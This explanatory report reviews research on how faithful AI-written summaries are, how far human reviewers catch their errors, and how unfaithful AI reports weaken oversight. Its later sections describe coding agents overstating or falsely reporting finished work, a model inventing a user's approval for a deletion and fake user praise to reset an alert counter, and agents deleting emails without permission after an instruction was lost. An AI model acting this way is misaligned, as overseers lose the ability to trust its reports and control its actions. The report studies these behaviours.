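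On this measure, 31% of the human-written summaries in health and science were framed, as were about 53% of those in political news. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded both rates. Length may explain some of the excess, since longer texts were slightly more likely to count as framed. Models trained on BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions.

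The reviewer was right that framing is unavoidable. Any summary of the falls trial has to put either the benefit or the harm first, and even at the BBC, nearly a third of summaries of health news were framed. But framing is worse when a summary adds a slant that its source did not have, or when a model describes similar cases differently depending on whom they involve.

*Frame In, Frame Out* can't distinguish slant added in the summary from slant already in the article, because its labels describe only the summary. For example, the article about meat may itself have mentioned a scandal.

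### Slant carried over from the source

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summarising features built into the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. The browsers produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. Automatic classifiers rated both the articles and the summaries for political slant and emotion.

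| Quality | Articles with it that got a more neutral summary | Articles without it whose summary gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Most of the political slant in the summaries came from the articles. Of the roughly 5,400 articles that leaned left or right, nearly 70% did not get a more neutral summary. Only about 5% of the 8,400 neutral articles got a slanted summary, so roughly nine in ten slanted summaries had a slanted source.

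In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) also found that models write political summaries closer to the centre. Of the nine models they tested, Grok 4 was by far the most willing to express a political leaning.

A calm summary of an angry article is not faithful to the article's tone, even though many readers would welcome calmer news. Someone who reads only the summary may mistake a campaigning piece for a neutral report.

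Toning down articles can also create a slant if it affects one side more. Summaries softened 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans but only 22.6% of those that were hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Edge's summaries softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. The other two browsers did not have this gap.

This could be political bias in the models, but Xia and colleagues suggest that it may instead reflect differences in how the articles express their views. For example, a summary can easily drop flattering adjectives about a politician, but it can't drop the criminal charges that an article is about. Comparing different articles can't show which explanation is right, because articles that praise a party differ in many ways from articles that attack it.

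### Swapping one attribute

A better test is to give the model two versions of the same text that differ in a single attribute. Both versions contain any slant in the source, so a consistent difference between the summaries must come from the model.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used the records of 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority. Each record was a social worker's description of the person's needs, 200 to 500 words long. The study left out records that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a copy of each remaining record with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith".

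The standard is called counterfactual fairness. For a record x, a gender a and the other gender a′, a fair model satisfies

P(summary | x, a) = P(summary | x, a′)

for every possible summary. A single pair of summaries can differ by chance, so Rickman compared word use and sentiment across 29,616 summaries. These came from four models: Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, both released in 2024, and the older BART and T5.

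Llama 3 had no significant differences in the words it used for men and women. BART and T5 had some. Gemma had the most, and its summaries mentioned physical health 5% more often and mental health 8% more often when the person was a man. It used "disabled" for 18 men and one woman, and "complex", usually about a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. These are some of its paired summaries:

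| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| He is "unable to access the community" | Despite mobility and memory problems, she "is able to manage her daily activities" |
| The hospital treated him for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 | She had "subsequent health complications" after a fall |
| He had "a serious fall and fractured bone" in his neck | The text describes her "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

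Most of the differences came from omissions. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis not in the record. The woman's summary in the last row contains nothing false, but a care manager who reads it would not learn that she had broken a bone in her neck. Because councils allocate care according to need, she could wait longer for help or receive less of it. The study did not test whether the summaries changed any decisions.

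Both newer models are small and now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They also do not establish that Llama 3 is free of gender bias, since Rickman cites another study that found more bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. But two models of similar size and age behaved very differently on the same records, so an organisation needs to test the model it plans to use.

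Swapping is also a good way to test the measuring tools. Before analysing the summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment classifiers on the swapped records. One gave different scores to otherwise identical texts about men and women, so Rickman dropped it. The scores from the other two had a correlation of only 0.09, which is a reason for caution about any study that measures framing with a single sentiment classifier.

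The method detects only slant that depends on the swapped attribute. If a model described every new drug as a "breakthrough", changing the manufacturer's name in the falls report would make no difference, and the model would pass. Swapping is also harder in political news. Exchanging the names of two politicians usually produces a story that the model can identify as false, and its wording might change for that reason rather than because of the party.

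### Summaries of many people's opinions

A public consultation can receive thousands of comments, and the officials making the decision may read only a summary. Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to close a road. Ninety support it, and ten object because ambulances would take longer to reach them. The summary "Residents strongly support the closure" is accurate, but it omits the ambulance delay, which the council most needs to know about.

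*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this kind of task, using ten questions about technology and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings, because general-purpose model judges' ratings never correlated above 0.4 with the human ones. The small model's predictions reached a correlation of about 0.48, which is still only moderate.

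For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and defined "minority" in two ways. One definition covered people who believed their opinion differed from most Americans'. The other used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual among those on the same side or topic. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Minority group | Tariff policy | How AI changes life |
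|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves a minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 | 0.04 |

For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. The largest gap, 0.08, is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

Neither definition quite matches what a council would mean by a minority view. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. One person who claimed a minority opinion had only written that they were unsure about the effect of tariffs, which was a common answer. The unusual opinions included a comment about using AI to help ferment kombucha, which a policy summary could reasonably leave out, and an argument that tariffs help restart public conversations about race, which it perhaps should include.

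Whether a lower score is unfair depends on how much space a rare view deserves. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which examines summaries of several news articles at once, distinguishes "equal fairness", which gives each side balanced coverage, from "ratio fairness", which gives each side coverage in proportion to its share of the sources. For the road closure, equal fairness would give the ten residents as much space as the other ninety, while ratio fairness would give them about 20 words in a 200-word summary, enough to mention the ambulances.

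Proportional coverage seems the better default for a consultation, although a serious safety objection deserves a mention even if only one person raises it. The gaps in the table show that minority opinions were less well represented on average. That could happen even in a proportional summary, so the gaps don't show whether the models met either standard. The study also had no human-written summaries of the same comments, so it is unclear whether council staff would do better.

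*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) points out that standard summary scores can also miss it when a summary reverses a speaker's position from opposition to support. A council that relied on such a score might not notice that its summary had turned the ten objectors into supporters.

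## Do people notice the errors when they review AI text?

Reviewers catch some errors in AI-written text and miss many others. In the most direct test, doctors missed about two-thirds of the serious errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging because clinicians there change much of what the software writes, but it doesn't show which errors they missed. Reading a faulty summary can also distort a reviewer's memory, which matters when they have only their memory to check the summary against.

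### Checking with and without the source

A reviewer who doesn't have the source can find an error only if the text looks wrong, such as when a summary of the falls trial swaps the figures for the two groups. A specialist might also recognise a claim as medically implausible. But if the summary gave the placebo figure as 24 instead of 22, no reader would have reason to doubt it.

A reviewer who has the source can find any false statement by comparing the AI text against it. This takes time and close attention, and FaithBench showed that even specialists can miss errors.

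To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source and check whether each important detail appears in the summary. Without the source, the reviewer can only suspect an omission when the summary lacks something they expected to see. A doctor who knows that drug trials normally report side effects may wonder why the summary mentions none, but can't tell what they were.

### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies

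Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in a simulated inbox. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which called for different kinds of checking:

| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed to catch it |
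|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Careful reading of the draft |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current advice |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| A stomach bug suggested for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | The parent's message and medical knowledge |

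PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors (65%) missed each of the four errors. Only one doctor corrected all four, so the other 19 "sent" at least one faulty reply. Because the average is so close to the 65% minimum, all four errors must have had similar miss rates. A typo was apparently about as hard to catch as a child's emergency, which only five doctors flagged.

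Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed the error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. People can therefore edit a text without checking it properly.

The study had only 20 doctors, so a miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors did not know them and nothing depended on the replies. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The drafts were also answers rather than summaries. The outdated vaccine advice, for example, was a failure of factuality that comparing the draft with the patient's message would not have revealed.

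Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, because people tend to check a system less carefully the more reliable it is. If so, better models could make fewer errors, but reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve text, so its figures don't show how often a reader would accept a false sentence. According to the review, fluent, confident writing plausibly makes automation bias more likely,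 but none of the studies found for the review had tested this directly.

### What happens in real inboxes?

Doctors in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but clinicians answering real messages ignore most of them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that average use in live trials was no higher than 20%. In one of these trials, by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts overall and only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all the drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged, a much lower rate than in the simulation, where 35% to 45% of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

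In another live trial, doctors tended to keep a draft's pleasantries but change its substance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials almost always needed to edit the drafts before sending them.

However, clinicians may leave a draft unused for reasons unrelated to its quality. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of their drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Low use also does not show how many errors remained in the replies that clinicians sent. Clinicians seem to be more selective in practice than the simulation suggests, but nobody appears to have measured how well they catch errors in the drafts they use.

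### Errors in notes from recorded consultations

Ambient scribes can make errors when speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript and when a language model turns the transcript into a note. If the software transcribes a dose incorrectly, the note can be faithful to the transcript and still be wrong about the consultation. A doctor who compares the note with the transcript will not find that error. They would need the recording or a good memory of the consultation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that products differ in whether they keep recordings.

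Some speech-recognition errors are easy to spot because they make no sense. Dutch-speaking cardiologists report two in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. Their AI scribe turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", meaning plant care, and the heart medicine nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. In the second case, the speech-recognition software probably mistranscribed the drug's name and the model then wrote up the result as a symptom.

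The cardiologists also caught a line advising the patient to continue chemotherapy. The patient had described their cancer history, but a cardiologist would not normally give that advice. The line looks like a summarising error, and it is more dangerous than "plant care" because it would look ordinary in a medical note.

Speech-recognition errors can be just as plausible. O'Kane and colleagues describe a system that changed the wearing time in an orthodontic facemask instruction from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that error without hearing the recording, but might not notice a change from 16 hours to 14. Systems also often dropped or misrecognised sounds such as "mm-hm", which can be a patient's only answer to a question.

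### How much does human review remove?

O'Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is strong evidence that people can catch errors, but it matters who reviews the notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted the errors in dictated notes at three points. The counts include minor errors, such as wrong punctuation.

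| Type of note | After speech recognition | After a professional transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 83 office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |

The transcriptionists removed about 95% of the errors in both the discharge summaries and the office notes. By the time the doctors had signed, the remaining errors had fallen by 16% in the discharge summaries and 59% in the office notes. The errors that reached the doctors were presumably harder to find, so these percentages don't show that doctors are worse reviewers. But transcriptionists can usually listen to the dictation, while a doctor who signs a note may only reread it. A hospital that replaces the transcriptionist with a language model and keeps only the doctor's signature can't assume that review will be as effective.

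These notes were dictated, so the doctor had chosen the content and the reviewer mainly had to check the wording. Notes from ambient scribes need more checking because a model also selects the content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* analysed clinicians' edits to drafts from 200 consultations. Most edits concerned medical content, especially orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Edits to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common.

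*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians corrected factual discrepancies and adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded. Some edited extensively, while others used the AI scribe only for the sections they considered reliable. Clinicians edited the assessment and plan most heavily, where a wrong inference could do the most harm.

The number of edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes does not measure what share of the errors they catch. Some edits add details that the clinician never said aloud or reorganise a passage that was already correct. The count also leaves out every error the clinician overlooked. To measure detection, researchers would have to use the recording to list the errors in each draft independently, then check which ones remained in the signed note.

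Omissions are probably the errors reviewers are most likely to miss. O'Kane and colleagues note that they may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. They are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions or deleted words with all six scribes it tested.

In Asgari and colleagues' study of medical notes, omissions were more common than inventions but less often serious. O'Kane and colleagues report that 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of the inventions. That is about six serious inventions per 1,000 sentences of notes and six serious omissions per 1,000 sentences of transcript. A transcript normally has more sentences than the note, so there were probably more serious omissions than serious inventions.

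### Can a wrong summary change what the reviewer remembers?

A doctor who signs a note without replaying the recording checks it against their memory of the consultation, and an employee who approves the minutes of a meeting does the same. This check works only if reading the summary doesn't change what they remember.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this with a video in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers used two versions of a 25-second animation in which a red car reaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The only important difference was that one junction had a stop sign and the other had a yield sign.

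ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were first asked for factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words, and each model summarised each version five times. Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The summaries left out 51.6% of the central details on average, and 60% of the summaries added something that was not in the video. One stated that the pedestrian had not entered the road.

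The models had to interpret moving images rather than summarise a document, and the sample was small, with two nearly identical clips and a single prompt. These error rates therefore can't be compared with those for written sources.

In the second part of the study, 328 people watched one of the videos and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 two-choice questions about the original video. The critical question was whether the sign was a stop sign or a yield sign. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% answered it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. Guessing would give 50%, so people who had seen the sign themselves did no better than guessing after reading the wrong summary.

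Participants still remembered some of the video, since 96.6% of their answers about whether it was day or night were correct. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), it made no difference whether the researchers told people that an AI or a human had written the summary. Nor did people's trust in AI or familiarity with it.

The two parts of the study are less closely connected than they may seem, because the researchers edited the misleading summaries to name the wrong sign instead of using the models' own errors. The experiment also did not test whether leaving out the collision would make people forget it. Most people who had seen the video would probably notice that omission at once, but someone who had only the summary could not. A road sign is a smaller detail, more like a dose or a date in a medical note.

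The gap of 38.8 percentage points may also overstate the harm done by a wrong summary. The comparison group read a correct summary, which may have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten. A group that read no summary would have separated this benefit from the harm.

Some people may also have missed the sign and given the answer they had just read, in which case no memory was changed. The result is much the same for a reviewer, because someone who takes the answer from the summary can't use their memory to correct the summary.

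Psychologists have known about this effect for decades. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of an accident, then gave them information that changed a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. The misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it just after the slides. That is a bad sign for reviewing, because a reviewer reads the summary immediately before deciding whether it is right. But a doctor often reviews a note soon after a consultation they took part in, so they may remember it better than someone who watched a short clip a day or two earlier.

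### Summaries and conversations

A smaller study did not find a clear effect from summaries. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT and colleagues, including Loftus. They had 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. After a short unrelated task, some people read a GPT-4o summary of the article, others discussed the article with the model, and a control group did neither. For half the people in each of the summary and discussion groups, the model mixed false statements with true ones.

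People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had more false memories of the article than any other group. Those who had read a misleading summary had slightly more than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This result is compatible with the video study. Only 36 people read a misleading summary, too few to rule out a moderate effect. They had also read the article shortly before, while Sim and colleagues left at least a day for memories to fade. Participants could also answer "unsure", an option the two-choice test did not offer. Together, the studies suggest that a misleading summary does more damage when the original memory has weakened, but they differ in too many other ways to establish this.

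Conversation seems to have a stronger effect than reading. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot that interviewed witnesses misled 36.4% of them, compared with 21.6% for a survey. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a doubtful sentence in its summary may therefore be more likely to be misled than one who only reads the sentence, if the model repeats its error. Neither study tested this. The effect on confidence is unclear. The 2024 chatbot made people more confident in their false memories, but in the later study, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they remembered.

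### Does trust follow accuracy?

The doctors in the simulated inbox showed no sign of trusting accurate drafts more than faulty ones, so their trust was not a useful guide to which drafts had errors. All but one of them sent a faulty reply during the session, yet afterwards 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. These ratings may be a fair view of the average draft, since 14 of the 18 were sound.

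In *LLM or Human*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied how readers judge research summaries by showing 69 people with knowledge of machine learning three kinds of abstract: those written by the paper's own authors, those edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and those Llama wrote from the full paper. Half of the participants knew which kind they were reading, and the other half had to guess.

Readers correctly guessed who or what had written an abstract in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give. They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts that the model had written entirely. They wrongly took clear writing as a sign of a human expert in one case and awkward phrasing as a sign of AI in another.

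Readers reported more trust in the edited and human-written abstracts when they knew the origin. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the edited abstracts was 0.83 with disclosure and 0.28 without, and for the human-written ones it was 0.78 and 0.38. For fully AI-written abstracts the averages were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.51. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in these too, because the first figure was statistically different from zero and the second was not, but that does not show that disclosure made a difference.

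The study can't establish whether readers trust accurate abstracts more than inaccurate ones, because the researchers did not vary how faithful the abstracts were, and readers did not have the papers to check them against. It does show that readers judge trustworthiness by features such as clarity and the presence of numbers, which an unfaithful summary can also have.

People's reported trust in AI text may also not match how they act. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants had an AI summary and user reviews to help them decide. They mostly ranked the summary as less influential than the reviews, but it was the more influential source about twice as often as they reported. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. A reviewer who claims to be sceptical of AI text may therefore still accept much of it.

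### Do expertise, warnings or more time help?

Experienced reviewers seem less likely to be misled by an AI's errors, but they are still misled by some. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as entirely normal in 63.3% of readings without the AI, but in only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% in both cases. In the mammogram experiment, however, even the most experienced readers gave far fewer correct ratings when the AI was wrong.

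Both experiments tested people who had the source image in front of them. An expert who reads only an AI-written note has less to work with. A doctor can recognise that a draft misses the signs of ketoacidosis, or that ten minutes a day is far too short for an orthodontic facemask, but can't tell from medical knowledge whether the patient mentioned taking ibuprofen for six months or six weeks. The doctors in the inbox study missed most of the errors even though all of them were practising physicians.

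General warnings have not worked well. Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not protect their memory of the crash video. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. One likely reason is that a general warning applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help reviewers decide which ones to check.

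There is less evidence on how long people spend reviewing AI text. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. That is long enough to reread a note carefully but not to replay most consultations, so these clinicians probably did not rely on the full recording. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with access to AI drafts spent more time reading messages and no less time replying. They may have been checking the drafts, or the drafts may have given them more to read.

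Closer reading may make people more critical. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, participants answered detailed questions about one of three versions of an abstract before choosing their favourite. They chose the version they had examined only 22% of the time, less than the 33% expected by chance. But being more critical of a text doesn't necessarily mean finding its errors. A proper test would give reviewers the same faulty summaries with different amounts of time, and would separately vary whether they had the source, because rereading a summary can't reveal a detail it leaves out.

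## How do unfaithful texts weaken oversight of a whole process?

The people in charge of a hospital, a police force or a software project see little of the work themselves. They rely on written accounts to find out what is going wrong. The argument that unfaithful AI text weakens their oversight has four steps:

1. To correct a process, people have to notice its faults.
2. To notice the faults, they need an accurate account of the process.
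3. If an AI writes the account, errors in the account can hide its other errors.
4. Later decisions and records then build on the errors that nobody noticed.

The first two steps are too strong, because people can prevent some faults without noticing them. A mail program that deletes nothing until the user clicks "confirm" will stop an AI that has lost its instructions from deleting mail without approval, even if nobody realises the instructions are lost.

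People who see the result can also notice a fault despite a false account. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a coding agent (a system in which a language model edits files and runs commands by itself) reported that it had repaired a database. The user restarted the server and got the same error messages.

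Results are not always so quick or so clear. If a summary of the falls trial leaves out the kidney problems, the hospital may learn of them only when its own patients fall ill, and may not connect the illness with the drug. This weakens the second step to the claim that people need some evidence that does not come from the faulty account. The account's errors matter more when people have less of that evidence.

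### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 documents, and 50 of them contain a serious error. One group of reviewers consults the source and catches 60% of the errors. Another group reads only the AI text and catches 10%.

| | Reviewers consult the source | Reviewers read only the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors caught | 30 | 5 |
| Serious errors left | 20 | 45 |
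| Error rate that the reviewers' records suggest | 3% | 0.5% |

The 60% may be optimistic, since the doctors in the simulated inbox caught only about a third of the faulty drafts, even though they could see the patients' messages.

The 25 extra errors are only part of the harm. The true error rate is 5%, but a manager who counts corrections will see a rate of 0.5% in the second group, compared with 3% in the group with better reviewers. A manager who sees the 0.5% rate may reasonably decide that the system needs less review, when it needs more.

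### Agents that report on their own work

Coding agents are a good test of the third step because the software logs what they do, so researchers can compare the log with the agent's report. Users often hand over a task, come back later and read the report without checking it against the log.

Yang and colleagues sampled one report from each of 435 real sessions and checked it against the log. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported. They also classified 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

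Much of the work behind these claims was real. In one case, an agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. A reviewer who took the passing tests as proof that the task was complete would have accepted the report.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6). These figures cover only errors that a user noticed. An unnoticed error adds no messages or agent time at first, which makes the reports look more reliable than they are.

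Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested more directly whether errors in an agent's account of its work hide errors in the work itself. They planted defects in sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and asked 12 models to review the files. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it.

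In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In these runs, the agent claimed its review was complete 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time and disclosed it 19.6% of the time.

| Files opened | What the report conveyed | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Some | The review was partial | 367 of 478 (77%) |
| Some | Nothing about the gap | 273 of 650 (42%) |
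| Some | The review was complete | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |

The false claims did not cause the agents to miss defects. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% when they had not. The honest reports missed the largest share, partly because many came from a task whose defects were hard to find. But their readers knew the review was unfinished and could ask for the rest.

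The last column adds up to 993 of the 1,702 missed defects (58%), all in runs whose reports claimed full coverage or did not mention the unread files. The agent missed these defects because it had not read those files, and the reports then removed the reader's main reason to suspect a miss. This supports the third step, at least when the same gap affects both the work and the report.

The rates do not apply to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and complicated because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. The 37% from real sessions is a better guide to everyday use, but it includes small errors as well as serious ones.

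### Are newer agents more honest?

Developers report large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that misrepresents its work as interfering with people's ability to supervise it. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at maximum reasoning effort. In another test, where the task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

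*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) used a similar design, with missing files and disabled tools. According to Smyth and colleagues, the agents in that study hid the obstacle and reported success.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that these models make fewer false claims of completion than earlier models did. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the card for the previous version, Claude Fable 5. When asked to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5.

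Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a failing test appears in the session, while nothing there flags a file the agent never opened. An agent can therefore report the failures it sees honestly and still misreport what it left out.

In rare cases, a model has written a false record of human oversight. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Fable 5.1 found one instance in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving it. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that received no human response. It reported praise from a user whose name it had made up, and reset the counter.

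Anthropic estimates that the broader kinds of behaviour behind these two cases occur in less than 0.01% and less than 0.001% of monitored completions, respectively. But an auditor who read only the text would find a user's consent in the first case and a recent human response in the second.

### Instructions lost when a session is condensed

In the fourth step, later work builds on unnoticed errors. Yang and colleagues describe a small case in which an agent added four items to a six-item to-do list and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. The project's status file also had the wrong total. The agent corrected both after a user asked how the list had grown so quickly. Without that question, later sessions could have started from the wrong number, as happens when a model edits a document that an earlier edit has damaged.

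This kind of dependence is routine in long sessions. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the software has a model summarise it, deletes the original from the model's input and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary then becomes the agent's main account of what the user wanted.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 when sent a neutral message such as "continue".

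The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the sessions, including 28 of the 30 in which the agent deleted emails. The agent did so in 37% of the sessions where the summary had lost the instruction and 8% of the rest. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell only to 13, possibly because a summary could also change the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

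The lost instruction was a form of oversight, because it meant a person would check the list. The user had no sign that this check had disappeared.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their authority when they had the full text or a condensed version that kept the limits on that authority. When the condensed version left out those limits, the violation rate was 87%, so the problem is the omission rather than shortening in itself.

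Estimates of how often instructions disappear vary widely. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, only 17% survived on average. But they inserted these instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens, many of them stitched together from separate conversations, and most of the models that wrote the summaries were fairly weak.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 instructions survived. This is probably closer to normal use. The losses were uneven, however:

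| Type of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues also found evidence against the fourth step. On long programming and research tasks, compacting more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files.

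Rules about how to do the task are often not in those files. One set of tasks had three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one of them, and the tenth was missing about two. Each summary draws on the one before it, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The test scores measure whether the program works, so a manager who tracked only the scores would see no change when a rule was lost. The lost rules can't explain why agents started cheating, though, because the cheating in these runs began before the first summary was written.

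### Police reports from body-camera audio

Software such as Axon's Draft One writes the first draft of a police report. According to *SB 524* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill, the software works from the audio of an officer's body camera, and the officer has to review and finalise the draft.

A draft can be faithful to the audio and still leave out anything nobody mentioned. If a driver raises both hands and neither the driver nor the officer comments on it, the draft won't include it unless the officer adds it.

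The officer can check the draft against the recording or against memory. No study seems to have been published on how often officers replay the recording before they sign. Replaying it would take up much of the time the software is meant to save, so many officers probably rely on memory. The car-crash experiment suggests this is risky, because reading a wrong account can change what people report having seen.

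Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, as Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports. Its main requirements are:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." GovBuddy's *SB 524* gives this wording.
- **A signature.** The officer must confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
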